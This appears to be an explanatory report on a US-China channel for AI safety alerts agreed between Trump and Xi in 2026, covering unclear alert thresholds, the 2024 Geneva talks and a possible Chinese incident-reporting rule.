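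The White House said in September that the leaders had agreed to speak of "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua's English summary of the Shenzhen meeting still uses "artificial intelligence". The difference may be only stylistic, but it could matter if the two governments had to decide which systems an alert should cover.

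On 17 November the talks were still due that month. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. By 5 December neither government appeared to have announced that the November round had taken place. It may have happened in private or been postponed.

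China and the United States held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, mostly through diplomats and security officials. Later that year, Xi and then-President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, which Asia Society calls the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries up to mid-2026. The Geneva channel ended after the American presidency changed hands. Asia Society attributes this mainly to a lack of institutions with both technical skill and authority over advanced models.

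The new channel could lead China to adopt a domestic incident-reporting duty sooner. To send a warning, the two governments need at least a working definition of a serious incident and an office that receives the facts. China could write both into a ministry measure without waiting for the AI Law. Xi and Trump are due to have another chance to discuss the channel at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.
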